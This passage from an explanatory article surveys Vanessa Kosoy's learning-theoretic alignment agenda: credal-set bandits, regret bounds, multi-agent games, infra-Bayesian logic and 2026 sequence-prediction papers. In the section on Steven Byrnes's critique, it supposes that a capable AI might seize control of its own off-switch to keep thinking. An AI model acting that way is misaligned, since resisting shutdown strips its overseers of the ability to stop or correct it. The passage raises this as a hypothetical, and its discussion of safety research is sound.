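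Someone, evidently Kosoy, replied that an agent touches the stove only to explore, and that early chemists must have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already done its exploring. The replier then conceded that a regret bound does not rule the behaviour out, but argued that a natural learning algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis favoured it. An attempt to state a stronger requirement, that the agent should converge to a policy that remains optimal when a little noise is added, failed because a vague hypothesis and a more detailed one can both be true without any policy being optimal for both. The tentative conclusion was that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove now and then. Matolcsi was right about what regret bounds guarantee. The 2024 and 2025 results are bounds of the same kind, so an agent that satisfies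 them can still get only its maximin value when the environment allows more.

### Bandits with credal sets

By then Kosoy was already giving more weight to algorithms. In a 2022 comment that is almost certainly hers, she wrote that a good update rule is nice to have, but that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice. She also questioned whether learning guarantees had needed the update rule at all. The comment shows no name, but its writer reports having derived the bandit bounds that became the thesis. The update rule was also less new than the 2020 posts might suggest. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges that it is equivalent to one the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described in different mathematical language.

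In Kosoy's thesis, each arm has a fixed credal set. The agent does not know these sets, but it knows a class of hypotheses about which arm has which set. In each round the agent picks an arm, an adversary picks a distribution from that arm's set, and the agent observes an outcome, which can contain more information than the reward. This is a zero-sum game, and Kosoy measures the agent's regret against the game's value.

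The thesis builds on a standard bandit algorithm called Upper Confidence Bound (UCB). With rewards between −1 and 1 and a total of N rounds, UCB gives each arm the score

(average reward so far) + 2√(ln N / number of pulls)

and pulls the arm with the highest score. For N = 10,000, the bonus is about 0.61 after 100 pulls and 0.12 after 2,500. If an arm's high score turns out to be accurate, the agent is already playing a good arm. If the score is too high, each pull shrinks it, so the mistake cannot last. With K arms, regret stays below 8√(KN ln N) + 3K. If the best arm beats the next best by a gap g, it also stays below 16K ln N/g + 3K. For four arms and a million rounds, the first bound is about 59,500. With a gap of 0.5, the second is about 1,800.

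Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, applies the same idea to hypotheses. Among those that still fit the observations, the agent optimistically favours one with a high guaranteed reward, meaning the expected reward in the worst case the hypothesis allows. It then plays the arm that is best under that hypothesis. If it earns the guaranteed reward, it has nothing to regret, and if it earns less, it has evidence against the hypothesis.

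UCB's bounds get worse as the number of arms grows and give no guarantee when there are infinitely many. The classical solution is to assume that the expected reward is a linear function of an arm's features, which makes the bounds depend on the number of features instead. Kosoy analogously assumes that the credal sets are defined by linear equations. For example, an arm might make red and black equally likely without fixing the probability of green. She also works out cases in which an arm fixes certain probabilities or conditional probabilities and leaves the rest open. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case, but many credal sets can't be defined by linear equations.

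Under these assumptions, regret grows as √N up to logarithmic factors, or only logarithmically if there is a suitably defined gap. These are the classical rates, so allowing for an adversary within each hypothesis does not change how regret grows with time. The bound also depends on the dimension of the hypothesis class and on two parameters that describe the geometry of the credal sets. Kosoy proves lower bounds that show how regret must scale with each of these quantities in special cases.

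### A general theory of regret

Appel and Kosoy dropped the linearity assumption. One of their motivating examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but describing the people around it requires a set of probabilities, and those people may react to what the robot did earlier. Most earlier work on learning in MDPs with credal sets trained the agent in a simulator and used the sets as a margin of error around the simulator. Appel and Kosoy's agent learns from the real environment.

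The theory extends the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced to measure how hard a classical learning problem is. In each round, a good agent should either earn close to the best possible reward or learn something that separates its hypotheses. The coefficient measures how far the agent can fall short of both. Let Q be the agent's current belief about what each arm does, and let p be the probabilities with which it picks the arms. One version of the coefficient is

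the minimum over p of the maximum over M of [ max f_M − E f_Q(a) − γ E D²(Q(a) → M(a)) ],

where E is the average over arms drawn from p. The first two terms give the shortfall if M is true. The last term subtracts a credit for information, with γ setting how much it is worth. D is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. The arrow is needed because M(a) is a set: the distance is 0 if the belief lies anywhere inside it. A belief of 35% is at distance 0 from the interval from 30% to 45%, since nothing the agent expects to see would count against that hypothesis.

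For example, suppose arm 1 pays $1 half the time, and the agent believes arm 2 pays $1 in 40% of rounds. Its two hypotheses are that arm 2 pays at least 40% of the time and that it pays at least 80% of the time. Let p now be the probability of pulling arm 2. Under the first hypothesis, arm 1 is better, so the shortfall is 0.1p, and the agent gets no credit for information because its belief fits the hypothesis. Under the second, the shortfall is 0.3 + 0.1p. The squared distance from 40% to 80% is about 0.088, so with γ = 10 the credit is 0.88p. After subtracting the credit, the larger of the two totals is lowest when they are equal, at p ≈ 0.34. The agent should therefore pull arm 2 about a third of the time, even though it currently believes arm 1 is better.

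The algorithm repeats this calculation in every round with an updated belief. Appel and Kosoy update the belief by imitating a prediction market, because averaging past outcomes can leave the agent too optimistic. If rewards keep falling, for instance, the average of the past is always higher than the present reward. In the market, each hypothesis is a bettor with some wealth, and the forecast gives more weight to richer bettors. After each outcome, wealth flows to bettors whose credal sets fit it better than the forecast did. An extra bettor, the pessimist, gains whenever the reward is lower than forecast, which stops the forecast from staying too high for long. Kosoy was encouraged by the resemblance to logical induction, an earlier MIRI theory that uses a similar market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

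For MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, the resulting regret bound is on the order of H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithms. Tian and colleagues had earlier obtained a bound of H²(SAT²)^(1/3) for games against an unknown opponent, which are mathematically equivalent to MDPs with credal sets, with Murphy as the opponent. In 2023 Kosoy listed generalizing their result as a next step, and the 2025 framework does this.

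If constants and logarithms are ignored, the new bound is about 224,000 for H = 10, S = 5, A = 4 and a million episodes, while the old one is about 2.7 million, or 12 times as large. The new bound is not always smaller, because it grows faster with the number of states. By the same rough calculation, with 100 states instead of 5, it is smaller than the old bound only after about 400 million episodes. For the linear bandits in Kosoy's thesis, the 2025 paper keeps the √T rate and makes the bound proportional to the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of its square.

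The general upper and lower bounds do not match, so the theory does not give the exact difficulty of a problem. They are close enough to determine which hypothesis classes allow regret to grow as a power of T with an exponent below 1. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient, which is a more practical limitation. No one knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T regret in the episodic case. One is known for zero-sum games in which the agent can see its opponent's moves, but an agent in the real world does not see which distribution nature has picked. The episodes also restart, so no mistake is permanent and the result does not answer Matolcsi's point about traps.

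Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (June 2025) applies a related idea to pure prediction, where the learner can name several possible answers at once.

### Games between agents

An agent that prepares for Murphy is already playing a zero-sum game, which is why Kosoy told Filan that optimal play in such games was trivial. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states the result more carefully. Two infra-Bayesian agents that can randomize converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, if each has a suitable model of the game among its hypotheses. The agents do not need to be designed for each other. An earlier MIRI proposal, reflective oracles, let agents model one another exactly, but only if they all used the same oracle. The 2025 regret bound adds a rate of learning for zero-sum games played in episodes.

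For other games, Kosoy conjectured that infra-Bayesian agents would end up playing only rationalizable strategies. These are the strategies left after repeatedly removing every strategy that is not a best response to anything the other players might still do. Each agent would then be guaranteed its maximin value against the remaining strategies. Suppose Alice can play safe for a certain $1, or take a risk that pays $5 if Bob cooperates and nothing if he burns the money. Bob gets $2 for cooperating and nothing for burning, whatever Alice does. If Bob might do either, Alice can guarantee herself only $1. But burning is never Bob's best response, so if he plays only rationalizable strategies, she can guarantee herself $5.

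Kosoy reports no proof in the 2023 status report, and its section on games does not mention rationalizable strategies. She acknowledges that deriving classical game theory from learning theory may be the wrong goal. As an alternative, she considers superrationality, in which agents cooperate because they reason alike.

One of several proposals in the report is to study large populations whose members are matched at random and almost never meet the same opponent twice, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. Under mild assumptions, any stable state of such a population is close to a Nash equilibrium, but nobody has shown that learning agents reach one.

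Another starts from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players are in a Nash equilibrium if both always defect or if both play tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move). Kosoy assumes that players choose better strategies more often but not always. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat does worse than defection only in the first round, so players will often choose it. Once they do, it earns far more than defection, so mutual defection does not last. She conjectures that this kind of play in repeated games generally leads to outcomes in which no player could do better without another doing worse, provided strategies are simple machines with enough states.

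A note added later to the report mentions "infra-Bayesian haggling", a 2024 proposal on superrationality. It is a new research direction and does not change the status of the 2021 conjecture.

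## The turn to efficient algorithms, and who does the work

Kosoy told Filan in 2021 that she hoped infra-Bayesian beliefs would give rise to a logic that is easier to compute with than classical logic. She also hoped that an agent could learn about programs, and so about part of mathematics, by running them. Both ideas were still research directions in 2023. Kosoy's 2026 papers address the more basic problem of how an algorithm can learn complicated patterns quickly.

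### A logic of credal sets

Credal sets can be combined with "and" and "or", much as statements can. "A and B" is the set of distributions that are in both A and B. "A or B" contains every distribution in either set, plus all mixtures of them, so that the result is convex. This system includes ordinary logic, because a plain statement corresponds to the set of all distributions that assign it probability 1.

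In the new logic, however, "and" does not always distribute over "or" as it does in classical logic. Let A, B and C be the beliefs that a coin lands heads with probability 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 respectively. "A or B" is the whole interval from 0.2 to 0.8, so "C and (A or B)" is C. But "(C and A) or (C and B)" is empty, because C shares no distribution with A or B.

Kosoy wanted to write hypotheses in this logic. Classical logic is hard to compute with. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be true, and once "for all" and "there exists" are added, no algorithm can settle every case. In 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* offered only "hints" that infra-Bayesian logic might be easier. The full version of the logic also lacked a complete definition of what its sentences mean. A simpler, first-order version had one, but seemed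 less natural for describing an agent's environment.

*Infra-Bayesian Logic*, a post from July 2023, tried to repair the full version and failed. In that version, sentences can be about beliefs as well as things, so every operation has to be continuous, meaning that a small change in the input beliefs should make only a small change in the output belief. "And" is not continuous, and the post found no alternative setting in which everything worked. It leaves open whether the problem is technical or a sign of something deeper.

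The first-order version does work for finite sets and covers all the post's examples. In one of them, a hidden process swaps between two states at every step, with a bounded error. The agent observes nothing useful, so its interval of probabilities for each state widens over time. An agent could use such descriptions as its hypotheses and give the shorter ones more weight. This would be an infra-Bayesian counterpart of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment and favours those that short programs can generate. The post is about what the sentences mean and does not test whether the logic is easier to compute with.

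### Agents that run programs

In what Kosoy called Turing reinforcement learning, the agent has access to a computer, the "envelope", and treats it as part of its environment. The agent can run any program and see the output, so it can learn regularities among computations the way it learns regularities in the world. She mentioned using this for a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega replaces the coin with a calculation, such as whether some distant digit of pi is even.

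By 2023 she had renamed these "metacognitive agents", because reinforcement learning theory usually assumes that there are no traps, and traps had become a main reason for the idea. An agent at the edge of a ravine cannot safely test a bridge by crossing it, but it can run calculations about the bridge. Kosoy proposes writing the agent's prior about the outside world as a program. Finding the best plan then becomes a question about computations, and the agent can experiment with those freely because running a program seldom does irreversible harm. The agent might also use what it learns to improve its own learning algorithm, which would be the self-improvement mentioned in the interview.

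No agent can have a complete and correct hypothesis about all computations, because the truth about them is uncomputable. The setting is therefore nonrealizable, which makes it a natural application of infra-Bayesian beliefs. Logical induction already assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, but Kosoy objects that it has no guarantees about achieving goals and gives no useful rates of learning. It also learns from theorems that arrive in a fixed order, while a metacognitive agent should choose which programs to run.

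She suggests starting from existing algorithms for identifying an unknown finite automaton, a simple machine with a limited number of internal states. The learner can run the machine on any input, or propose a candidate and receive an input on which the candidate is wrong. It can identify the machine with a number of questions polynomial in the machine's size. The 2023 report leaves open whether a planning agent can be built on such a procedure.

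### A language for a structured world

The first problem in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is limited computation, and infra-Bayesianism does not solve it. Standard methods for MDPs take time that grows with the number of states. A room with 20 objects that can each be in 10 states has 10²⁰ states, so any realistic agent has to exploit the fact that the room consists of separate objects.

Kosoy therefore wants a new language for hypotheses that is rich enough to describe the real world, with a prior that favours hypotheses with short descriptions. The agent should also be able to find a near-optimal policy for each hypothesis in polynomial time and, leaving traps aside, learn with low regret which hypothesis is right. AIXI uses computer programs as its hypotheses, which meets the first two requirements but not the others, because a short program can run for a very long time or never stop.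 Kosoy calls the search for a better language "compositional learning" because the hypotheses would be composed of simpler parts.

Infra-Bayesian logic was one candidate language for describing environments. Another builds environments from parts that do not interact and fast processes nested inside slow ones. An agent can compute the best policy for such an environment in time polynomial in the length of the environment's description, but Kosoy still listed regret bounds for this language as future work.

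She also thought it plausible that deep learning already works because it has a prior of this kind. She gave studying this lower priority, partly because many academics were already working on it and partly because a breakthrough could make AI more capable.

### Three papers on predicting sequences

The first substantial results came in a series of papers from March, July and September 2026. They deal with a much simpler task than acting in the world, in which a predictor guesses each symbol of a sequence before seeing it. A mistake bound limits the number of wrong guesses on every sequence of a given length and complexity. The bound involves no probabilities, so it cannot fail through bad luck.

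In *Stringological sequence prediction I*, Kosoy (2026) wants a predictor that runs efficiently, has a strong mistake bound, and becomes nearly perfect on a rich class of deterministic sequences. Earlier methods generally achieve at most two of these. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, deep learning lacks strong proved bounds, and for several efficient statistical methods with good bounds, the only deterministic sequences they can handle are repeating ones. Her solution draws on stringology, the study of algorithms on strings.

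One measure of complexity in the paper is the size of the smallest straight-line program that produces the sequence. Such a program is a list of rules, each of which joins together symbols or the results of other rules, without loops. For example:

- X₁ = ab
- X₂ = X₁X₁ = abab
- X₃ = X₂X₂ = abababab

Continuing to Xₙ gives a string of length 2ⁿ from n rules, so 20 rules produce 1,048,576 symbols. Such programs can also generate sequences that never settle into a repeating cycle. The Fibonacci word, for example, starts with 0 and 01, and each later stage joins the two before it, giving 010, 01001, 01001010, and so on.

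The predictor, LZP, uses LZ77, a standard data compression method, instead of searching for the smallest program. LZ77 cuts a sequence into pieces, each of which is either a new symbol or the longest stretch that has occurred earlier. The number of pieces is never larger than the size of the smallest straight-line program. LZP finds every earlier occurrence of the current piece and counts each one as a vote for the symbol that followed it.

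If the winning vote is wrong, at least half of the voters were wrong and drop out. There are fewer than n voters at first, so the predictor can make at most log₂ n mistakes before only correct voters remain, plus one on the first symbol of the piece. With m pieces, the total is at most m(1 + log₂ n). The string abab… has three pieces (a, b and all the rest), so for 20 rules the bound is 3 × 21 = 63 mistakes in over a million symbols, though LZP actually makes at most three.

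LZP also stores the past in compressed form, using on the order of m log n bits for a fixed alphabet, and each step takes time polynomial in that size. If m grows no faster than a power of log n, as for the Fibonacci word, the total running time is proportional to n up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy knew of no earlier work that used LZ77 for prediction. A 1992 method based on a related compressor, LZ78, has a regret bound on the order of n/√(log n), measured against a simpler class of predictors. Ignoring constants, this bound is about 224,000 for a million symbols, compared with about 400 mistakes for LZP on a sequence like the Fibonacci word.

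The second paper, *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026), deals with patterns spread out through a sequence instead of sitting in unbroken blocks. In the Thue–Morse sequence, 01101001…, the symbol at position t, counting from zero, is 0 if t written in binary has an even number of 1s, and 1 otherwise. A two-state automaton can compute any symbol by reading the binary digits of t. Reading the first digit first splits the sequence into a first half and a second half, and the first paper gave an algorithm for this case. Reading the last digit first splits it into even and odd positions, which calls for a different learning algorithm, and the second paper provides one.

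Both depend on choosing the base in which to write t, and real data seldom have an obvious one. Kosoy therefore defines a broader measure, arithmetic repetition complexity. It is the number of statements needed to determine the sequence, where each statement either gives the symbol at one position or equates two evenly spaced subsequences. Five statements are enough for Thue–Morse at any length. Two give its first symbols, 0 and 1, and the other three equate position 2t with t, 4t + 1 with 2t + 1, and 4t + 3 with t. This measure is never larger than the number of LZ77 pieces, so it covers everything in the first paper. The predictor runs in polynomial time, but its memory has no useful bound.

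Kosoy (2026) recovers the memory bound in *Stringological sequence prediction III* by giving up some generality. The paper uses "zipline programs", whose rules interleave strings instead of joining them end to end, so that abc and xyz become axbycz. In a layered zipline program, each rule draws only on the next layer or on single symbols, and all rules in a layer interleave the same number of strings. The complexity of a sequence is the largest number of rules in any layer of the best program. The predictor's mistakes and memory are both proportional to this complexity, up to logarithmic factors, as long as one fixes in advance how many strings a rule may interleave. Memory grows exponentially with the number of options allowed for that choice.

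In the table, n is the length of the sequence and m is its complexity by the measure in that row. Constants are left out, and the alphabet is fixed.

| Paper | Measure of complexity | Mistakes | Memory and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part I | LZ77 pieces | m log n | m log n bits; near-linear time if m stays small |
| Part II | States of an automaton that reads the position in base k, last digit first | km log(km) log n | m(k log m log n + (log n)²) bits; near-linear time if m stays small |
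| Part II | Arithmetic repetition complexity | m log n | Polynomial time; no useful memory bound |
| Part III | Width of a layered zipline program | m, up to logarithmic factors | Memory m, up to logarithmic factors; near-linear time if m stays small |

The third paper describes this as a possible trade-off between efficiency and expressive power. Kosoy bases it on a comparison of the algorithms she has found, not on a conjecture about which problems are hard to compute, and she leaves open whether a better algorithm could avoid it.

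According to the first paper's statement on AI use, Kosoy wrote the introduction and created the core mathematics with minimal AI help, and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the other sections from her notes. The notes contained the algorithms and proof sketches but not every detail of the proofs. She reviewed the results and takes responsibility for them. The second paper has no such statement alongside its acknowledgments.

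None of these predictors uses credal sets or the maximin rule, and the guarantees are only useful for sequences with little randomness. In Kosoy's 2021 example, the even-numbered bits are all 0 and the odd-numbered bits are random. LZ77 then produces about n/(2 log₂ n) pieces, and the mistake bound comes to about n/2, which is no better than guessing every bit by tossing a coin. LZP may do better than its bound, but the bound doesn't show that it learns the pattern in the even bits, which an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is meant to capture.

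Moving from prediction to action adds another difficulty. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy describes an agent that earns a reward only after typing the right password. A password of 30 binary digits takes 30 bits to describe but up to about a billion attempts to find. A predictor sees the correct answer after every guess, so the number of mistakes it makes can stay roughly proportional to the complexity of the sequence. An agent often sees only that it failed, so no regret bound can depend on description length in the same way.

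### Byrnes's critique and Kosoy's own assessments

In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021), Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like algorithms, had questioned whether algorithms of this general kind could ever become powerful enough. Byrnes pictured Kosoy's approach as updating the probabilities of a list of hypotheses. This seemed safe because no part of such a procedure pursues a goal, but Byrnes expected it to stall far below human ability.

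To judge what will follow from an idea that a researcher is about to write down, an AI must be able to come up with the idea itself. Byrnes thought this requires a system that is rewarded for productive thoughts and learns to seek them out. Such a system might find it useful to take control of its own off-switch to keep thinking. In that case, nobody could prove a regret bound without first dealing with the system's internal goals.

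Kosoy replied in notes inside the post and in the comments. She agreed that an agent needs to learn how to think, and said Turing reinforcement learning was meant to formalize this. She denied assuming any particular kind of algorithm, since a regret bound is a standard that any reasonable learning algorithm, including deep learning, should meet. A system with the wrong internal goals would show up in her theory as a harmful hypothesis in the prior. She answered the complaint that her proofs seemed to make hard safety problems disappear too easily by comparing them to proofs in cryptography, where a proof of security covers every possible attack, including ones nobody has thought of, as long as its assumptions hold.

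She explained what a proof would have to cover, but didn't show that one is possible for a system as capable as Byrnes had in mind. That part of her answer depends on metacognitive agents, which were still a research direction two years later. The 2026 predictors don't settle the question either. LZP keeps a list of earlier positions and removes those whose predictions are wrong, which is close to the kind of procedure Byrnes considered safe but too weak.

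Byrnes also suspected that infra-Bayesianism might be computationally intractable, and preferred methods based on prediction markets. Kosoy saw no reason to think her theory less tractable, and pointed out that those methods only make forecasts, while hers also specifies how an agent should act. The 2025 algorithm by Appel and Kosoy combined the two approaches by using a market to update infra-Bayesian beliefs, but it is computationally inefficient, so Byrnes's doubt about tractability remains unresolved for the general case.

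In the 2023 report, Kosoy was "fairly optimistic" that the agenda would lead to a solution to alignment, but found it much harder to say whether it would do so in time. She thought that progress had been good for the hours invested and that no obstacle had cast doubt on the whole project, but that most of the work still lay ahead. She planned to bring in more researchers. She disputed the view that adding people to an alignment programme helps little, saying that hers had many problems people could work on in parallel.

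When the first sequence paper came out in 2026, Kosoy said the most serious criticism of the agenda was the gap between its theory and practical algorithms. Until then, she wrote, its models had been either toys, such as simple bandits, or algorithms that no computer could run in practice. She presented the paper as the first major step towards closing this gap. At the least, it should lead to models of agents that favour simple explanations and are more realistic than AIXI. The new complexity measures might also help explain why deep learning generalizes well, an idea that experiments could test. Her most ambitious hope is a practical way to build AI without deep learning.

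The next steps are to handle random processes and richer languages, and then agents that seek rewards. The later steps are robust reinforcement learning (where infra-Bayesian beliefs would return), metacognitive agents, and "formal computational realism" (apparently her newer name for infra-Bayesian physicalism). She argues that completing this sequence would solve two problems: how to make sure that a trained system pursues the goal it was trained for, known as inner alignment, and how to build an agent with limited computing power that would maximize something specific in the physical world, such as the amount of diamond. She said she already had concrete leads for random processes and reward-seeking agents, and saw no barrier in principle. The published papers cover only the first stage, in which the predictor never has to choose an action that changes what it sees next.

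### A group of two

Kosoy now works at the Technion in Haifa and at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her undated funding request on the website Manifund, describes CORAL as a team of two, Kosoy and Appel. CORAL's main areas were compositional learning, metacognitive agents and situations with several agents. It had spent about $400,000 over the previous year.

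MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund paid Kosoy directly. The rest of the money came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and a donor lottery that Effective Ventures ran. The acknowledgements in the first 2026 paper also include the UK's AI Security Institute and the funder Coefficient Giving.

Kosoy asked for enough money to employ a third researcher for about a year, but the request raised nothing. The risks she listed included failing to find a suitable person and hiring someone who turned out not to be skilled enough.
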